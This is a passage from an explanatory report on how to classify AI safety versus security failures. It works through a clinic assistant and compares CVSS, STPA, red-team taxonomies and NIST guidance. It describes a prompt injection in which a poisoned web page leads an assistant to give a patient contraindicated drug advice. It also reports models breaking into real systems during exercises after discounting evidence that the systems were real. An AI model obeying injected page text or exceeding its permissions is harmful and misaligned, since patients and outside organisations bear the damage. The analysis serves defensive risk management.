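Companies often rate vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a number from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the score for a flaw that stays within one system is the sum of an impact term and an exploitability term, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. The impact term is

6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

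C, I and A stand for the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no effect, 0.22 for a low effect and 0.56 for a high one. The exploitability term is about 2.84 for a flaw that an attacker can easily exploit over a network without an account, but only if the victim does something such as clicking.

The Copilot flaw that Permiso found had a high effect on confidentiality and a low effect on integrity. Its impact term is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.78), or about 4.22, which gives the official score of 7.1. If it had no effect on confidentiality, it would score 4.3.

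Case 2 can be scored in the same way if the assistant's reply counts as data whose integrity matters. Its score is 4.3 if the effect on integrity is low and 6.5 if it is high. Neither score depends on what the reply recommends, so an attack that promotes red ginseng could score the same as one that promotes thalidomide to a pregnant patient.

Microsoft (2026) has scored a flaw in an AI assistant on integrity alone. Its June entry for a "tampering" vulnerability in Copilot lists a high effect on integrity and none on confidentiality or availability. The flaw's CVSS score was 6.5, which is medium on that scale, but Microsoft rated it Critical. The entry does not specify what an attacker could alter, so it is unclear from the entry whether Microsoft would treat a manipulated answer the same way.

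Barlow (2026) argues in *Beyond CVSS* that the score suits security flaws but not harmful output, whose severity depends on the product and its audience. Hateful text, for example, does more damage in marketing for a children's book than in an internal document. Barlow proposes that each company define its worst outcomes and pay for reports according to those, regardless of how sophisticated the method is. Barlow writes for Intigriti, a bug-bounty company that sells this service, but the argument fits the clinic well. The clinic could rank recommending a contraindicated drug as most severe and making an awkward joke as least severe.

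CVSS 4.0 has a Safety metric for predictable injuries from the exploitation of a technical vulnerability. Barlow treats this separately from harmful model behaviour. Case 2 seems to fit both categories, because an attacker exploits how the assistant reads web pages and the predictable result is that a patient bleeds.

Another approach is to rate the system as well as the flaw. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* describes part of a framework for ranking AI vulnerabilities. An organisation assesses its AI system's autonomy and influence periodically rather than for every report. A flaw in a clinic's assistant could then be given more weight than the same flaw in a program that suggests film titles. The clinic would still need its own scale to rank drug recommendations by how harmful they are.

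### A common flaw report

Some researchers want one report format for security and safety problems. Piao and colleagues cite *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) as one of the calls for standardised reports, legal protection for the people who file them, and a way to pass reports along the supply chain. Reports need to be passed along because the company that sells an assistant often did not build its model. Microsoft already tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. A patient who got bad advice at the clinic would probably not know which company's model had produced it.

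Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mention AI, and 18% of the others, include a safe-harbour clause, which gives legal protection to researchers who follow the rules. Someone who tests whether a medical assistant can be made to recommend thalidomide may reasonably want that protection before telling the company.

For case 2, a common report might contain the patient's question, the reply, the model version, the web page's address, how many attempts produced the advice, and the result when the page contained no injection. A security team could then trace the injection while a safety team worked on the recommendation, without first deciding whose problem it was. Microsoft, through its shared portal, and OpenAI, by transferring reports between programmes, already do some of this internally.

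The report would also have to say that the patient takes warfarin, since the advice might be harmless to someone who doesn't. That is private medical information, and the relay could send it to several companies. The clinic could replace the real record with one for an invented patient who takes the same medicines, if the attack still worked.

Much of the form would have to be filled in automatically, because a patient sees only the assistant's reply. Unless the assistant keeps a list of the pages it read and attaches it to the report, the clinic would probably treat case 2 as an ordinary mistake and leave the poisoned page in place, where it could affect other patients.

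## Whether one framework can cover both

If the clinic mistakes case 2 for an ordinary error, it may not look for the poisoned page. Researchers have proposed several definitions of safety and security to make such cases easier to classify. These definitions give fairly clear answers for case 1, the stolen records, and case 4, the mistake without an attacker, but they differ more on the cases in between.

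### Where to draw the boundary

Lin and colleagues distinguish the two fields by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to "avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes" and AI security as its resilience to "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations".

Under this test, the same advice can fall into either category, depending on its cause. The ibuprofen recommendation is a security problem if it comes from a poisoned page, as in case 2, and a safety problem if it comes from a gap in the training data, as in case 4. The distinction helps an engineer who knows the cause, because taking down the page would fix only the first problem. It is less helpful to a pharmacist who has only the reply and needs to know which team to call.

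Ghosh and colleagues, who tested NVIDIA's research assistant, treat safety as the wider goal. They define it as preventing or mitigating "unacceptable outcomes to people, organizations, or society", whether "accidental or adversarial". They define security as protecting the agent and its assets "against adversarial compromise", and they treat a security failure as one possible cause of a safety harm. One of their examples, adversarial input that makes an agent give out harmful or misleading information, fits case 2 well.

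The paper does not use these definitions consistently. Elsewhere, safety covers undesirable behaviour such as bias and hallucination, while security covers threats and misuse. The paper also classes an agent that impersonates a person without permission while negotiating with suppliers as a security risk, although nobody has attacked the agent. In the end it uses the two terms interchangeably. This causes few problems in a paper about harm to users, but a company that did the same could lose track of which risks need a specialist in attacks.

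In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) treat AI security and AI safety as "complementary dimensions of a unified risk framework". They define security as accountability for AI together with protection from "unauthorized use, availability attacks, and integrity compromise", and safety as helping AI systems behave "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values".

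One part of their taxonomy sorts attacks into 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, and the other lists 25 categories of harmful content. A tester could therefore record case 2 twice, as a prompt injection and as harmful content. Chang and colleagues argue that real attackers combine the two, for instance by getting past a content filter and stealing training data in the same attack. They also rate their own framework against others on seven dimensions, giving it full marks on all seven and no other framework full marks on more than one. Although this is a self-assessment, their complaint that most security catalogues leave out harmful content is fair.

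Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, distinguish safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety prevents harm that a system does to the world around it, and security protects the system from malicious outsiders. An attacker can compromise a system that then injures someone, so protecting people often requires protecting the system. On this view, case 2 is a security failure followed by a safety failure, and managing the risk means preparing for both.

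### Recording the cause and the harm separately

Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's products to find their weaknesses, does not have to choose one field for each incident. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a failure by the system involved, the actor, the technique, the weakness and the impact. The actor may be a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into the failure by accident. The impact may concern security, such as stolen data, or safety, such as harmful content. Here is how the clinic could describe the two cases of bad advice:

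| Part of the description | Case 2 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|
| System | The assistant, with its web search and access to records | The same |
| Actor | The author of the poisoned page | A patient with an ordinary question |
| Technique | A hidden instruction | None |
| Weakness | The model obeys text on a page; nothing checks its advice against the patient's medicines | The model has a gap in its medical knowledge; nothing checks its advice against the patient's medicines |
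| Impact | Safety: dangerous advice | Safety: dangerous advice |

The two cases differ in who caused the problem and how, but a check against the patient's medicines could stop both replies. This shared weakness is easy to miss if a security team handles one case and a safety team the other.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with the possible impacts and work back to the ways an adversary could cause them. This suits a clinic, which knows that it must not endanger patients on warfarin long before it knows who might want to harm them. The scheme fits case 5 less well because its safety impacts all concern harmful content. An assistant's misuse of a staff login therefore has to be classified as a security impact with a harmless actor.

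OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts the risks of Operator, an agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf, into three sources. These are a misaligned user, who asks for something harmful; a misaligned model, which makes a harmful mistake; and a misaligned website, which tries to manipulate the agent. This division lets a developer test each source separately. Operator refused 97% of the harmful agent tasks in one internal test, but prompt injections still succeeded in 23% of 31 scenarios, down from 62% without safeguards.

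The sources are hard to separate. Later in the same document, OpenAI calls prompt injection "the final category for model mistakes", because the model mistakenly follows an untrusted instruction. Both descriptions are accurate, since the website's author meant to cause harm and the model failed to resist. A record that allows only one source would therefore leave out part of the explanation.

Some safeguards work against more than one source of harm. Without safeguards, OpenAI's agent Operator made 13 troublesome errors in 100 typical tasks. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI then trained the agent to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email, and reported that this cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. The confirmation also gives a user a chance to stop an email prompted by a malicious website.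 It would not help the patient in case 2, because OpenAI reserved confirmations for actions that "affect the state of the world", and a drug recommendation is only a reply.

### Starting from unacceptable losses

Safety engineers in fields such as aviation use a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They start with the losses nobody would accept and work back to the behaviour that could cause them. They look for failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. A security extension, STPA-Sec, follows the same early steps and then adds deliberate attacks to the possible causes. Analysts can therefore decide what to protect before they guess who might attack it.

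In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to AI agents. Their example is an agent that moves meetings that clash. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails colleagues the reason. Nobody attacked the agent, so Lin and colleagues would presumably call this a safety failure, while a security engineer would see a loss of confidentiality.

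Doshi and colleagues do not need to settle that question. They list the people the agent affects, work out what each of them values, and define a possible loss for each value. Here the user values privacy, so the loss is a leak of private information. They then identify the behaviour that could cause the loss and write a rule against it.

For the clinic, the list of losses could be short:

- A patient is injured.
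- A record reaches someone with no right to see it.
- Someone, or the assistant itself, uses the clinic's systems without permission.
- A patient goes without help they need.

The last item is included because an assistant could avoid the other three by refusing every request. Case 2 could lead to the first loss. Its hazard, meaning the dangerous situation that could cause that loss, is that the assistant has advised a patient to take a medicine that their record rules out.

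The analysts next draw a map of who controls what. The clinic sets the assistant's rules, the assistant advises the patient, and the patient decides what to take. The assistant gets its information from the patient's messages, the medical record and the web. In STPA, a controller needs an accurate model of what it controls, and many accidents happen because that model is wrong. In case 2, the assistant relies on a false claim that ibuprofen is safe for this patient.

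The analysts then consider how each piece of advice could go wrong. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applied STPA to software built on language models, using a checklist of six kinds of failure. Applied to a question about painkillers, the checklist gives these examples:

| Kind of failure | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Absent | The assistant does not warn the patient against ibuprofen |
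| Incorrect | It recommends ibuprofen |
| Mistimed | It gives the warning after the patient has taken the tablets |
| Wrong sequence | It recommends a painkiller before reading the patient's list of medicines |
| Prolonged | It repeats old advice after the patient has started taking warfarin |
| Stopped early | It names a suitable painkiller but leaves out the maximum dose |

Case 2 is the second row. A study of attacks could easily overlook the other rows. Two of those are omissions, which made up most of the severe mistakes that Wu and colleagues found.

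The analysts wait until this point to ask what might make the assistant recommend ibuprofen. The page could contain a hidden instruction or an invented clinical trial. It could also have been written in good faith but be out of date. Warfarin might be missing from the patient's record because another hospital prescribed it, or the model might lack the information that the drugs interact. STPA-Sec adds the hidden instruction and the invented trial to a list that would otherwise contain only accidents.

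Requiring the drug-interaction check described earlier would deal with most of these causes, whether the web page was malicious or just old. The check would miss the interaction if the record did not mention warfarin, so the assistant should also ask what else the patient takes.

Doshi and colleagues propose four ways for software to enforce such rules: it can require a step, block it, allow it without asking, or refer it to a person. The clinic could require a look-up of prescriptions before any reply about medicines, block a recommendation that fails the check, allow answers about opening hours without a check, and send doubtful cases to a pharmacist. Once the software has identified a reply as being about medicines, it can guarantee the look-up, because the look-up is a tool call. But it may miss some of these replies, or some of the recommendations in them.

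The method is still largely untested on agents. Doshi and colleagues checked their rules on a formal model of the calendar agent, where an analysis program found no violations in the sequences of steps it explored. They had not yet built software to enforce the rules on a working agent. They recommend the method for agents with a narrow job, because it is hard to write precise requirements for a general-purpose assistant.

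*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* raises a different objection, that STPA-Sec neglects security problems that are not also safety problems, such as breaches of confidentiality. The calendar example suggests that analysts can avoid this by listing a leak as a loss. Still, the method protects only against losses that somebody has thought of, and doctors might overlook stolen passwords just as security engineers might overlook a missing warning.

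An attacker can also target the rule itself, for instance by changing the table of interactions. A list of causes does not show how hard an opponent will search for such gaps, so the clinic would still need people who try to break the check.

### The five cases under each scheme

| Scheme | 1. Records sent out | 2. Contraindicated drug | 3. Request in disguise | 4. Wrong advice | 5. Exceeded permissions |
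|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division by intent | Security | Security, leading to a safety failure | Unclear | Safety | Safety |
| Safety as the wider goal | Safety harm through a security failure | Safety harm through a security failure | Safety harm through misuse | Safety harm | Safety harm |
| Lists of attacks and harmful content | Attack | Attack and harmful content | Attack and harmful content | Harmful content, if a category fits | Neither list fits well |
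| Actor and impact | Attacker; security | Attacker; safety | User; safety | Ordinary user; safety | Ordinary user; security |
| User, model or website | Website | Website | User | Model | Model |
| Unacceptable loss | Privacy | Injury | Injury | Injury | Unauthorised use of the clinic's systems |

The intent test does not clearly classify case 3, because the patient deliberately bypasses a safeguard but does not want to harm the clinic or anyone else. Case 2 belongs with case 1 if the clinic wants to know how the attacker got in, and with cases 3 and 4 if it wants to know which patients are in danger. Most of the schemes record both the attack and the harm, but the division into user, model and website gives only the source of the problem. The loss-based analysis covers both attack and harm, but it lists the attacker among the causes rather than in the name of the loss.

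Recent events show that case 5 can happen on a much larger scale. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. No outside attacker directed them. The models had been instructed to attack a fictional target and told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents disclosed by then as closer to operational failures. After further study it blamed misalignment, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. The intent test would probably classify these incidents as safety failures, although the affected organisations had suffered security breaches.

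### How official documents define agent security

US government agencies have started to treat such failures as part of agent security. In January 2026, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* invited comments on risks from adversarial data, such as prompt injections, and from insecure models, such as those with poisoned training data. It also included the risk that models "may take actions that harm security even in the absence of adversarial inputs". The request covers cases 1 and 5 and the injection in case 2, but not the mistaken advice in case 4.

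The Federal Register notice (2026) refers readers to the part of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework on "secure and resilient" systems. According to Qi and colleagues, that framework lists safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. It recommends that safety work learn from fields such as transport and healthcare, while AI security can draw on NIST's separate cybersecurity guidance. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report that respondents widely agreed that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting for agents.

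Nine months after the request, NIST, NSA and CISA introduced the term "control incident" for failures without an attacker. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI) defines it as an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits set by its operator. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it.

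Case 5 fits this definition if one unauthorised booking is significant enough. Case 1 does not, because the attacker's page directed the leak. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, although NIST, NSA and CISA say it may also apply to those that deploy them. A company using it would need to find out whether an attacker was involved before deciding whether it had a control incident, which may take longer than stopping the agent.

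In November 2026, NIST published a draft with the same title as the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, and it still organises attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This makes sense for a catalogue of attacks, but an engineer who used it as a complete list of what can go wrong with an agent would miss case 5.

The industry's definition of agent security is closer to the January request. The Frontier Model Forum counts accidental harm as well as attacks, but it excludes criminals' use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, because in those cases the agent is doing what its user wants.

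The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, puts safety and security in one chapter but gives them separate commitments. The security commitment mainly covers preventing model theft and unauthorised access. Resistance to jailbreaking comes under safety, even though a jailbreak involves someone deliberately trying to defeat a safeguard. The chapter deals with large-scale risks from the most advanced models, so a clinic could not use it to settle who is responsible for bad advice about ibuprofen.

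Translation adds another difficulty because, as Qi and colleagues point out, Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both safety and security. During past talks on nuclear weapons, the United States often found safety technology easier to share than security technology, because details of its security could expose weaknesses. Negotiators therefore had to specify which they meant. An international agreement on "AI safety" could run into the same problem if one country thought it included defences against attack and another did not.

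### What a merger would lose

*Parallax* (2026) argues that a chat model produces content while an agent produces actions, and that existing safety research is poorly equipped for the security risks of agents. This is a reasonable argument for strict controls on tools, but the distinction between content and actions fails as a boundary between safety and security in case 2, where an agent's content causes the harm.

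A better reason to keep some separation is that risk has to be calculated differently for accidents and attacks. Accident rates are usually stable enough to estimate from past data, but an attacker looks for the rare failure and causes it on purpose. Qi and colleagues give the example of a fault that occurs by accident once in a million times but occurs every time for an attacker who controls the trigger.

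The difference can be written as two problems. Let L be the loss, d the design of the assistant, x an ordinary conversation drawn from the usual mix D, and a one of the possible attacks A. To reduce accidents, a designer minimises the average loss:

min over d of E[L(d, x)], where x is drawn from D

To resist an attacker, the designer minimises the loss from the worst attack:

min over d of max L(d, a), where a is any attack in A

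Some invented numbers show how the answers can conflict. Suppose the clinic is choosing between two designs:

| Design (invented numbers) | Dangerous replies in 100,000 ordinary conversations | Chance of dangerous advice after opening a poisoned page |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5% |
| B | 5 | 60% |

If the assistant also has n conversations in which it opens a poisoned page, the expected number of dangerous replies is 20 + 0.05n for design A and 5 + 0.6n for design B. Design B produces fewer when n is 27 or less. If an attacker gets the page in front of 100 patients, the expected number is 25 for design A and 65 for design B.

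A single risk score based on last year's incidents would favour design B if there were few attacks that year. But n, the number of attacks, can depend on which design is chosen, because attackers who discover that design B is easy to fool have a reason to plant more pages.

Thinking only about the worst case causes the opposite mistake. Qi and colleagues warn that an organisation focused on strong attackers might neglect simple measures that prevent accidents but that a determined attacker could get round. For example, an instruction in the system prompt to check the patient's medicines would not stop a skilled attacker, but it might prevent several of the ordinary mistakes in the table.

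A programme that merges safety and security can also neglect one of them. US rules already required makers of medical devices to manage safety risks, yet in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and legislation in 2022 required them to do so. Qi and colleagues also searched a technical report on Meta's Llama 2 model and found 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", none of them about attacks on AI. The word count is crude evidence. The medical-device example is stronger because those companies already had a formal process for managing risk, and regulators still found it necessary to add security explicitly.

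Cause can also matter after the harm. According to Qi and colleagues, a US company that installed no safeguards could be liable for the damage its model did. If the company had followed best practice and a user got past the safeguards, a court might decide that the user's act broke the chain of causation. They stress that the law is unsettled. A clinic that recorded only the injury and not its cause would lack information a court might need.

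Some security properties are also much easier to check than harm. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) proposes four: the agent should pursue only authorised objectives, each action should serve those objectives, commands should come only from authenticated sources, and information should not cross privilege boundaries.

Case 2 violates the rule about commands if the page contains a hidden instruction. If the page contains only an invented trial, there is no command to reject. The assistant is still trying to answer the patient's question, and no private information leaves the clinic. Case 2 then violates only the rule that each action should serve the objective. A checker could detect this only if it knew that ibuprofen was dangerous for this patient, which is a medical judgement. If all these results were combined in one score, a perfect record on leaks could hide dangerous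 advice.

### What separation would lose

Harms like case 2 can go unhandled if each team accepts only the half it recognises. Microsoft's severity table, which gives manipulated output no rating, shows how this can happen even in a company whose red team records both halves. Research funding has had a similar gap. Qi and colleagues note that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while a separate defence programme funded work on deceptive attacks. A study of case 2 under the first programme would have had to leave out the attacker.

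Separate teams may also build the same control twice, or each assume that the other has built it. The check on drug interactions serves both safety and security because it catches the model's own mistakes as well as the effects of a poisoned page. Either team alone might be unable to justify its cost. Even Lin and colleagues, who draw the sharpest boundary between the two fields, want safety and security specialists to work on a system from the start and test it together.

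None of these proposals compares organisations that merged their safety and security teams with organisations that kept them apart, so the case for any arrangement rests on examples. The examples support sharing the list of losses and the record of each incident, while keeping different methods for accidents and attacks. Security specialists would still search for the worst case, and clinicians would estimate how often ordinary advice goes wrong.

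The clinic would also need to make someone responsible for each kind of loss, such as a security engineer for leaks and a senior pharmacist for injuries from advice, whatever the cause. The pharmacist would maintain the table of drug interactions, and the security engineer would protect it and try to get past the check. If the assistant recommended ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin, the pharmacist could suspend its advice about painkillers before anyone had worked out whether the web page, the medical record or the model had caused the error.
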